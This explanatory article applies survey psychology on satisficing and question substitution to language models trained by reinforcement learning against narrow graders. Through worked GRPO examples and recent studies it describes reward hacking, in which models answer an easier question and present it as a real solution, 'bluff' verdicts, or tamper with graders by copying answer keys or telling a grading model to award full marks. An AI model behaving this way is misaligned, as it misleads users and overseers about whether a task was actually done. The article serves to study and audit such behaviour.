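# Satisficing and question substitution in language models trained by reinforcement learning

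## Satisficing, question substitution and training against a grader

Question substitution means answering an easier, related question and presenting the result as an answer to the question asked. People do this, and language models may learn to do it during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The risk arises when the score reflects only part of the task.

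In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on short patient histories that each end with four drugs, and the model has to pick the one that best suits the patient. The grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, compares the chosen letter with an answer key. For nine patients in ten, the best drug is the one doctors usually give for the condition. A model can therefore ignore the kidney results and the list of allergies, name the usual drug with a plausible paragraph of justification, and score 90%. It has answered a related question, which drug is usual for the condition, instead of which drug best suits the patient.

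Psychologists and survey researchers have long studied how people settle for a good-enough answer, and how they answer a different question from the one asked without noticing. Their theories help predict when a model might do the same, though some of their best-known demonstrations have held up much better than others.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer decides what counts as good enough, looks through the options in whatever order they come, and takes the first that reaches that level. If U(s) is the value of option s and A is the chosen level, any option with U(s) ≥ A will do. These include the best option but usually many worse ones too, and the order of the search determines which one the satisficer takes. Simon did not regard this as a failing, because finding the best option often takes more calculation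 or information than anyone has.

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher, applied the idea of satisficing to people answering questionnaires, first with Duane Alwin in 1987 and then in a full theory in 1991. His *Survey Research* (1999) restates the theory, starting from four steps that a careful respondent goes through. Tourangeau and Rasinski's *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988) had also set out these steps for attitude questions. Asked "How often did you see a doctor last year?", the respondent works out what the question means, such as whether a dentist counts (comprehension), searches memory for visits (retrieval), combines them into an estimate (judgment), and matches that estimate to one of the answers on offer (response).

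Krosnick distinguishes two ways of reducing this work. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly, perhaps recalling only the two most recent visits. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment and picks an answer the interviewer will find reasonable, such as "once or twice".

Three things should make satisficing more likely: a harder task, a less able respondent and a less motivated one. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the theory as a ratio:

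p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The expression is best read as showing whether each factor raises or lowers the probability, since its result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The expression also multiplies the factors, so a hard question should do more harm when the respondent is already tired.

Early evidence supported the theory's predictions about ability and difficulty, but gave less support to its prediction about motivation. When a questionnaire shows its answer options in a printed list, a weak satisficer should take the first acceptable one. Krosnick reports that in every such study that found an order effect, the effect favoured the early options. It was stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills. One experiment from 1927 found that order mattered more as questions became harder and respondents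 grew tired. However, the early paper *Satisficing* did not find more satisficing among people who cared little about a question's topic, and neither did a 1988 study of response order that Krosnick cites.

Later evidence is more mixed. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. These counts include effects that contradicted the theory, which were more common for some signs of satisficing than for others. For the order of response options, 22 articles reported effects that fitted the theory and 6 reported effects that contradicted it. For giving every item in a list the same rating, the counts were 15 and 12. Of the 64 articles that could have tested whether the factors multiply, only half reported any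 interaction between them.

Even these figures may overstate the support for the theory, because journals tend to publish positive results and very few of the articles measured satisficing directly. Roberts and colleagues also observe that researchers who find no effect usually conclude that their respondents were not satisficing, rather than question the theory. Someone applying the theory to language models can rely on the role of difficulty with some confidence, but the claim that its factors multiply is closer to a conjecture.

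### Attribute substitution

The second idea comes from Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who proposed in 2002 that many errors of intuitive judgment share one mechanism. As Kahneman (2002) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, a person who has to judge one attribute of a thing judges a related attribute instead, because it comes to mind more easily. For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer based on how easily they can recall quick break-ups.

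Substitution happens under three conditions. The attribute being asked about has to be hard to access, so nobody substitutes when asked for their birthday. A related attribute has to come to mind easily, and the person has to fail to notice or correct the substitution. Kahneman thinks people usually check their answers loosely, and offers a puzzle as evidence. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? People are tempted to say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. About half of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, although a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

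The most direct test of the idea is an experiment in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972). Participants read a sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., which described him as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, a dull writer with a taste for science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told the third group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was at school, from tests of doubtful validity.

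With evidence that poor, it makes sense to rely mostly on the size of each field. The experimenters had written the sketch to resemble students in the small fields, so resemblance and field size were negatively correlated (−.65). The ranking of fields by likelihood should therefore have correlated negatively with the ranking by resemblance. Instead, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of .97.

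That number compares group averages across nine fields, so it doesn't measure how many individuals substituted one question for the other. Kahneman replies that the averages would not vary so widely unless respondents largely agreed with one another. He also considers the objection that people took "likely" to mean "similar", and finds it implausible for educated respondents. In his account, they understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one.

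### How well the demonstrations have replicated

The most famous demonstration concerns Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism. In the original ranking task, 89% of respondents judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first description can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the task was to rank the descriptions by how well they resembled Linda, 85% gave the same order, which makes sense for resemblance.

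Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. They followed a 2001 version of the task that asks for frequencies. One group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and their average answer was 9.9. A separate group estimated how many are "bank tellers and feminists", and their average was 18.8. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists count as a medium-sized effect.

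The same participants read about James, a rebellious young man from a family of artists, but did not show the effect. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and 15.2 were Republican artists, which is the logical order. One possible reason is that the sketch of James evoked a weaker stereotype. People guessed that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 in 100 people like James were artists.

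Demonstrations that rely on the order of questions have held up less well. In a 1988 study, students reported how happy they were with life and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated in that order, but correlated at .66 when the dating question came first, as though students were now rating their love lives. According to the psychology blog Replication Index, which cites a 2005 meta-analysis, earlier questions generally have a small and inconsistent effect on life-satisfaction answers. A 1983 finding that the weather affects these answers has also been challenged. The research-methods blog Data Colada reported an effect close to zero in 90,000 Australian observations, though these covered the whole year, while the original study had picked days when the weather should matter most.

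People therefore do substitute one question for another, but only in some cases. A pair of questions can seem an obvious candidate for substitution and show none, as with James, so each suspected pair needs its own test.

### Effort and question are separate matters

Satisficing and question substitution can occur separately or together. In the drug example, a model might satisfice on the question asked by reading the patient's history, finding one drug that the patient can safely take, and choosing it without looking at the other three. Another model might substitute a neighbouring question and work hard on it, writing two thousand words that compare clinical guidelines for the condition but never mention the patient's kidneys. Strong satisficing in a survey involves both, because a respondent who skips retrieval is in effect answering "what would sound reasonable?"

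The separation matters for testing. The length of a response says something about effort and very little about which question the response answers.

### Reinforcement learning against a grader

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several responses to a prompt, and the grader gives each one a number called the reward. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make responses with high rewards more likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, but the reward often depends only on the final answer.

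A short program can grade a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question by comparing the answer with a key, and a set of tests can grade code by running it and checking the output. Training on reward from such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Essays, advice and research reports have no answer key, so developers often use a second language model to score the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People can also grade responses, but human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers commonly train another model to predict it and use the prediction as the reward.

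A narrow grader accepts some responses that do not answer the question asked. The grader in the drug example is narrow because it receives only the letter of the chosen answer and cannot check whether the patient's history affected the choice.

One widely used method for turning rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. With rewards r₁ to r_G for a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is:

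Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far a single update can move the model. If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose the model answers one patient's case eight times. In four responses it works through the patient's history, and in the other four it just names the usual drug, which happens to be right for this patient. All four shortcuts get a reward of 1. Working through the history is harder, and one of the four careful responses is wrong and gets 0. The group's mean reward is 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The advantages sum to +1.51 for the shortcuts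 and −1.51 for the careful responses, so training on this case favours the shortcut.

Training on a patient who needs an unusual drug has the opposite effect. If three of the four careful responses are again right and all four shortcuts are wrong, the totals are +3.10 for careful work and −3.10 for the shortcut. This effect is about twice as strong, but such patients come up one-ninth as often, so the shortcut still gains over the whole training set.

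### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

An interviewer hears an answer but cannot inspect how the person remembered it. Most graders likewise cannot inspect how a model reached its answer, and in both settings some low-effort answers pass. Kahneman's three conditions for question substitution apply fairly well to training: the question asked is hard for the model, a related question is easier and usually has the same answer, and the check does not tell them apart. The main difference is that in Kahneman's account people check their own answers, while in training the grader does the checking, whatever checking the model does for itself.

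Krosnick's prediction about difficulty also holds, but for a different reason. In the worked example, the shortcut gained because careful work failed one time in four. If careful work had never failed, all eight attempts on the ordinary patient would have earned the same reward and changed nothing. Only the unusual patients would have affected training, and they would all have counted against the shortcut. A harder task makes careful work succeed less often without changing the shortcut's success rate, while a more able model makes careful work succeed more often.

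The analogy with survey respondents does not hold for effort. Respondents save effort because it is unpleasant, whereas training moves a model toward whichever kind of response earns reward more often. A plain pass-or-fail grader gives a passing response of five thousand tokens the same reward as one of fifty, so it does not favour low-effort answers as such. If the neighbouring question takes longer to answer but passes more reliably, training will favour the longer response. A model also has no counterpart to the fatigue of a respondent at question 80, because its weights are the same at the last question as at the first.

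Penalties on length change this. Some developers subtract reward for long responses, or set a limit beyond which an unfinished response earns nothing. The extra length that careful work requires can then reduce the reward, so Krosnick's reasoning about effort applies again, almost in its original form.

A survey respondent's motivation has no direct equivalent in a language model. The nearest thing is the difference in reward between answering the question asked and answering a related one, which depends more on the grader and the set of tasks than on the model. A bored respondent's shortcut ends with the session, but training changes a model's weights, so a shortcut that one grader rewarded may persist in tasks that nobody scores. A model may also have picked up human shortcuts from text before reinforcement learning began, so finding substitution in a trained model does not show that the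 grader caused it.

It is best to leave open whether the model "knows" what it is doing. Kahneman describes substitution as a process that the person does not notice. Krosnick's wording suggests that satisficing is closer to a decision to lower one's standards, and Roberts and colleagues note that very few survey articles examine how far it is under conscious control. Question substitution, as defined at the start, depends on what the response answers and how it is presented, and a tester can check both without determining what happened inside the model.

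Survey researchers look for satisficing using attention checks (items with a known correct answer), patterns across many answers, and response times. Testers can adapt all three to models if they remember that a model has no incentive to answer quickly unless training created one.

### Errors, misreadings and tampering

A plain error is one of several failures that can look like question substitution in a single response. In a plain error, the model tries to answer the question asked but fails. For example, it reads the kidney results, misjudges what they imply, and picks the wrong drug. The two failures differ over many patients, because plain errors should spread over the three wrong drugs, while a model answering the neighbouring question will keep choosing the usual drug.

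An honest misreading is harder to distinguish from question substitution. If the prompt had said only "choose the best drug", a competent doctor might have taken it as a question about the condition in general, and the fault would lie with the wording. One way to check is to remove the ambiguity and see whether the behaviour goes away. Critics of the Linda problem had argued that people misunderstood "bank tellers and feminists", perhaps taking it to cover anyone who was either, so Chandrashekar and colleagues gave some participants the stricter phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Their average was 19.6, against 18.8 for the original wording, so ambiguity of that kind does not explain the result.

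Tampering means interfering with the grader itself. A model might edit the test file, find the answer key and copy from it, or add a line to its response telling a grading model to award full marks. AI researchers commonly use the term "reward hacking", which often covers both tampering and question substitution, but the remedies differ. Tampering calls for better security around the grader, while substitution calls for a grader that checks more of the task. Some cases are borderline. A program that simply returns the expected outputs for the visible tests leaves the grader intact and answers an easier question, namely which outputs will pass those tests. It counts as substitution if the model presents the program as a general solution.

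The same condition about presentation excludes some responses that would otherwise count as question substitution. A model that writes "I have not used the kidney results; the usual drug for this condition is B" has answered the neighbouring question but made that clear, so the doctor knows that they still lack an answer for this patient.

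## Writing down the question asked, the easier one and what the grader accepts

Before anyone runs the model, a tester auditing for question substitution can write out the question asked, with every requirement the task setter has in mind. In the drug example it might read, "Which of these four drugs best suits this patient, given the kidney results, the allergies and the rest of the history?" The tester then lists what the grader receives and compares, working from its code or rubric because a summary of its purpose may not show the gaps. For the drug grader, the only entry is whether the letter is right.

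The tester compares the two lists to find requirements the grader does not check. For each one, the tester writes a response that ignores the requirement and submits it. For example, "B, because doctors usually start with it" passes whenever B is the letter in the key. The neighbouring question is the easier task that produces such responses, which in this example is naming the usual drug.

The tester can now sort any response into one of three groups. A correct response passes the grader and answers the question asked. An accepted error passes without answering it. A rejected response fails. An accepted error need not contain anything false. For example, B may well be the right drug for that patient, but the response gives the doctor no reason to think so. The rejected group can include good answers, such as one that gives the drug's name where the grader expects a letter. Counting these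 separately is useful because they need a different fix.

Thinking up bad responses in advance will not find every gap. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how people used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model keeps rewriting a program and an evaluation function scores each version. Before a run, a critique agent checked the setup for known ways of scoring well without making useful progress. It caught the common ones, but others often emerged during runs. Users commonly launched an exploratory run, watched what happened, and restarted with a modified version. AlphaEvolve searches for programs and does not train the model, but a tester can work in a similar way by reading a sample of high-scoring responses and adding to the list any new errors that the grader accepted.

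### Common pairs

Some pairs of questions recur across tasks, and a tester can start by checking whether the task at hand contains one of them.

| Question asked | Neighbouring question | What a narrow grader checks | Example of an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rule explains these labelled examples? | What is the label of each example? | Whether the predicted labels match the key | A list of the positive examples, presented as a rule |
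| Which program meets this specification? | Which program passes the visible tests? | Whether the tests pass | A program that returns stored outputs |
| How does this result follow? | What is the final answer? | Whether the final answer matches the key | The right number after a derivation with a gap |
| What is the solution to the problem its author meant? | What is the solution to the problem as literally worded? | Whether the proof fits the wording | A trivial counterexample that the author would have ruled out |
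| Is this code unsafe, and what demonstrates it? | Is this code unsafe? | Whether the yes or no is right | "Yes", with no working attack |

Having the grader read the whole derivation helps, but some flawed derivations will still pass. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six language models competition-level proofs that human experts had already marked. For each model, they averaged the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. These averages ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Some models repeated a flawed step and approved it. Others supplied a missing argument themselves and then passed the proof.

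One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues tested uses this second habit. It tells the grader to repair the proof first, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Strictness alone works poorly, because when a prompt required step-by-step checking, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones.

### The Erdős problems

One experiment produced unusually complete figures on the gap between a problem as intended and as worded. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then marked as open. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it in ordinary mathematical prose, and a third revises it. These steps repeat until the solution passes the check or the agent reaches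 its limit on attempts.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report 212 potentially correct responses. Mathematicians could not give 12 of them a definite mark, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 were valid solutions to a different reading of the statement, often a trivial one.

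If Aletheia's checker counts as the grader, the 200 responses consist of 13 correct ones and 187 accepted errors. Most of these errors are mathematical mistakes, which a better checker could in principle catch. A grader that checked proofs perfectly but had no information about what Erdős meant would accept 63 responses, and 50 of them (79%) would still be accepted errors.

Only four of the 13 results appear to be new. Aletheia solved two of those problems outright and parts of the other two. For the remaining nine, it found existing solutions to five in the literature and rediscovered published solutions to four.

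Many of the unintended readings came from a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. One example is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences f and g into a third. In additive convolution, the nth term is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, such as 2 and 4 when n = 6. Dirichlet convolution instead sums over pairs with ab = n, such as 2 and 3 when n = 6. A theorem about one kind generally proves nothing about the other, so a proof can be correct and still not answer the question asked.

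### Was the wording at fault?

One objection is that Aletheia answered the questions it was given and the database was at fault. Feng and colleagues largely agree. They attribute most of the misreadings to nobody having given Aletheia the conventions for technical terms that Bloom's site lays out. Other statements were missing a condition, either because it was left out when the problem was added to the site or because the original lacked it.

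Problem 75, about colouring infinite graphs, shows how hard such faults can be to spot. The site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. The printed version was not trivial, and Aletheia solved it correctly. The team learned of the mistake only after consulting outside experts. The response is an accepted error, but it isn't evidence that the agent prefers easier questions.

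Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. They write that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to misread it in the way that is "easiest to answer", even where a human expert would see that nobody could have meant it that way. They connect this tendency with reward hacking, but they do not count such cases or compare Aletheia's readings with those of mathematicians who saw only the same prompts.

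Without such a comparison, the figures from the Erdős study cannot establish a preference for the easier reading, because the checker filters out failures. Suppose 100 problems each have a hard intended reading and an easy unintended one, and an agent picks between them by tossing a coin. It solves 1 of the 50 problems where it picks the hard reading and 25 of the 50 where it picks the easy one. Then 25 of its 26 valid solutions answer the easy reading, although the agent has no preference.

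Problem 654 is evidence against simple substitution, because Aletheia answered the easier question and then attempted the harder one too. The problem asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing half the points on one axis and half on the other, in mirror-image pairs. Every point is then equally far from both members of each pair on the other axis, which limits it to fewer than three-quarters of n different distances. Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules this construction out. In its response, Aletheia pointed out that condition and attempted the restricted version, but got that part wrong.

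A model-based agent can also interpret the same question differently in different runs. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Aletheia with two base models on ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test of AI. Experts considered the fifth problem ambiguous. With one base model, Aletheia solved it as intended. With the other, it took the term "slice filtration" in an archaic sense, and the reviewers marked the result as a misinterpretation without checking the proof. The wording made the mistake possible, but whether it happened depended on the base model or chance. Two runs on one problem are too few to tell which, and nothing in the paper suggests that the archaic sense made the problem easier.

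The Erdős study cannot show whether training caused any of these readings, because it used one agent with one base model and had no version from before reinforcement learning to compare it with. The checker was part of the agent at the time of use, so its approvals don't show what training rewarded. Missing conventions, habits picked up from human text and a reward for easy proofs could each have produced the same 50 responses.

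Google DeepMind (2020) attributed this kind of behaviour in reinforcement learning to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Training could still play a part, since an algorithm that works well will learn whatever a faulty specification rewards. An auditor should therefore record the 50 responses as accepted errors, whoever was to blame for the wording, and use the term "question substitution" only where the model could have told which question was meant.

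### Fixing the intended statement

Sometimes adding one condition to a question is enough to rule out trivial answers. Erdős problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. Without further conditions, setting b = n makes the two products identical and the gap equal to a, which can be arbitrarily large. Sothanaphan (2026) explains in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that requiring a and b to stay below n by a fixed proportion excludes such examples. The AI-generated proof that he writes up meets this condition. Looking for trivial answers before giving a question to a model is an easy way to find missing conditions.

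*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each has a single statement, fixed in advance and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. He also reviewed the statements that an automated pipeline had translated into Lean. The checking program accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the stored one. It also compares the definitions behind the statement, so a model cannot pass by redefining a term. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored zero. Bloom picked these problems for their difficulty and interest, so the scores are not comparable with the 13 out of 700.

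A proof checker tests the intended question only if the person who wrote the formal statement captured that question. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), most benchmarks for automated theorem proving put the final answer into the formal statement. People in a competition might have to find the largest number with some property, while a model taking the benchmark has to prove that the largest is 12. The checker then accepts a solution to an easier question than the one people faced.

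Expert referees can judge intent directly, but this takes more work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions in the second round of the FirstProof project, with two or three referees on each, and that the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

### When two readings are both reasonable

To test whether a reading is reasonable, the tester can give the exact prompt to several people who know the field, without showing them the model's response, and ask each to write down what an answer would have to establish. If nearly all describe the intended question, the wording does not justify answering a different one. If they split between two readings, both are reasonable. The readers should have only the information the model was given, because a mathematician who knows the conventions of Bloom's site might find a problem clear that would puzzle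 a colleague reading the prompt alone.

Erdős problem 741 has three defensible readings, so calling an answer to any one of them a substitution would be arbitrary. The problem concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set. That share may never settle on one value as the count goes higher, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open.

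A model may also answer an easier question because it doesn't know about the intended reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question admits from the number a particular model can reach. A question about *The Jungle Book* may have a different answer for each film of that name, but a model that knows only one of the films has only one reading to consider. The tester can therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation, to list the possible readings and pick the one the question's author most likely meant. If the list omits the intended reading, ignorance is the likelier explanation for the substitution. If the model picks the intended reading there but answers the easier one without saying so when it has to solve the problem, ambiguity is a much weaker explanation.

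The separate conversation is necessary because models seldom point out an ambiguity unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models typically answered more than 95% of questions, and that 80–95% of responses contained an answer with neither a refusal nor a clarifying question. The models rarely asked for clarification, even though they could often label a question as ambiguous when that was the task. The lack of a clarifying question is therefore weak evidence that a model saw no ambiguity.

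To distinguish a preference for easy readings from ordinary confusion, the tester can also collect ambiguous questions. The intended reading is the easier one in half of them and the harder one in the other half. A model that merely doesn't know the conventions should misread both halves at similar rates, while one that favours easy readings should go wrong mainly where the intended reading is harder.

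When both readings are reasonable, the remedy is to make the question clearer or let the model ask for clarification. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that models made incorrect assumptions more often as requests allowed more readings, under every strategy tested. It also found that models sometimes repeated questions the user had already answered. In most benchmarks and training runs, nobody is there to reply, so the prompt can instead tell the model to state which reading it has chosen. The grader then has to check that the question allows that reading.

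## Predicting when training will favour the easier question

Once a tester has written down the question asked and its easier neighbour, a short calculation gives a first estimate of which one training will favour. Suppose the grader always accepts the easier response and pays it b. An honest attempt at the question asked earns r if it passes, which happens with probability p, and nothing if it fails. The attempt therefore earns pr on average, and training should favour it when

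pr/b > 1

The rule follows from the way GRPO compares each response with its group. If k of the n responses in a group are of the easier kind, subtracting the group's mean reward gives these expected advantages:

easier response: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

For example, with b = 0.5 and r = 1, a group of eight responses might contain four answers to the easier question and four attempts at the original. If the attempts pass 40% of the time, the easier answers have an average advantage of +0.05 and the attempts −0.05. If the attempts pass 70% of the time, the averages are −0.1 and +0.1. The mix of responses affects the size of the advantage but not its sign. These formulas omit standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can move the threshold.

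Many graders give every passing response the same reward, whichever question it answers. Then b equals r, the ratio is p, and training favours the easier response if attempts at the harder question ever fail. An attempt that passes 95% of the time still earns less on average than a response that always passes. If the easier response passes only some of the time, its pass rate multiplies b. In the drug example, the usual drug is right for nine patients in ten, so careful work has to find the right letter more than 90% of the time to earn more on average.

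Training can favour the easier response only if the model sometimes gives it, because training can only reinforce what the model samples. If one response in a hundred is of the easier kind, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. When it was the opening "Certainly", the rate levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the trigger improved a response's chance of reward, multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start of training. Random errors, which a model cannot learn to trigger, mostly just slowed learning.

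### Testing the threshold on three tasks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the comparison by training models with rewards on both sides of the threshold. In their code task, the model is given a Python function and its specification, and must answer whether the function is "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b with no check. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is an accepted error, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff. They could have caught bluffs by running hidden tests, but chose not to so that each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the tests miss.

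The main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and asks whether a goal can be derived. An answer of "underivable" earns a reward of r if the model also lists every fact that follows and a checker confirms the list. An answer of "derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and b without one. Each underivable puzzle differs from a derivable twin in one element of one rule, so the model cannot tell them apart by their length or number of rules.

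In the third task, the model solves grade-school mathematics problems and earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't change any advantage, so b = λ, r = 1 + λ, and the threshold is λ = p/(1 − p). C. K. Chow derived the same rule in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. Here the sure reward goes to "I don't know", so collapse means that the model declines problems it could have solved. The task tests the same arithmetic, but declining isn't question substitution, because nobody would mistake "I don't know" for a solution.

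The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning began. They defined honesty on the programming and puzzle tasks as the share of buggy programs or underivable puzzles that the model judges correctly, and on mathematics as the share of problems it answers. They counted a run as surviving if honesty ended at 60% or more, and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less.

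| Task and starting model | p | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
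| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, and the prediction used no constants fitted to the results. However, the last two columns differ widely in some rows, and many entries come from a single run.

The extra training in the table raised p by rewarding only valid proofs and lists. With the same payoffs before and after (r/b = 1.39), the original three-level model had a ratio of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs. After the extra training, its ratio was 1.07 and it survived in all three.

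### Runs that recovered

Some runs that started slightly below the threshold survived because p changes during training. A checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. Meanwhile, in groups that contain both kinds of response, training favours the bluff, so attempts become rarer. Honesty recovers if p rises above b/r while the model is still making attempts. If the model stops making attempts before then, the collapse is permanent.

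To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control called a lottery, which rewards honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the supporting list is valid. The expected rewards at the start are the same as under the checker, but improving doesn't raise them. On two-level Datalog at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs under the checker, ending at 68–85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 0 or 1%. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed, while every lottery run collapsed.

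The success rate in the checked runs rose mostly because the models made better attempts, with little of the rise due to attempting easier puzzles. By the end of the runs at 0.95, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Better attempts accounted for about 11 of those points, and the choice of puzzles for about 1.

Recovery depends partly on luck. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs survived, although the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the competition between bluffs and improving attempts. Before the three-level Datalog runs at 0.92 finished, they recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended at 20–47%, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs. Developers with a ratio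 just below 1 should therefore not rely on the model's improvement to prevent collapse.

### When the easier answer is sometimes right

The simple comparison considers only the buggy programs, but half the programs in the code task are correct. Training on those teaches the model to say "correct" more often, including about buggy ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect as follows. Let h be the probability that the model answers "buggy" about a given program. Training on that program shifts the verdict in proportion to h(1 − h) times the difference in expected reward between the two verdicts. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. The difference in expected reward is pr − b for a buggy program and −c for a correct one, where c is the reward the model loses by answering "buggy".

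Summed over the buggy programs, the effect is W_t(p̃r − b). Here W_t is the total of h(1 − h) over those programs, and p̃ is the success rate averaged with the same weights. The correct programs contribute −sW_o·c, where W_o is their total of h(1 − h). The coupling s measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. A training step makes the model more honest when the two contributions add up to more than zero, which means

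p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s·W_o·c ÷ (W_t·b)

For the Qwen coder before training, s was 0.89, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and c equalled b, so κ was about 0.92. Honesty would rise from the first step only if pr/b exceeded about 2.1, where p is the plain success rate.

The derivation considers one small step at a time and replaces the coupling between individual programs with an average. It also implies that κ shrinks during training, because the model soon becomes nearly unanimous about the correct programs, which reduces W_o and brings the threshold back towards 1. A run that starts between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore dip before it recovers.

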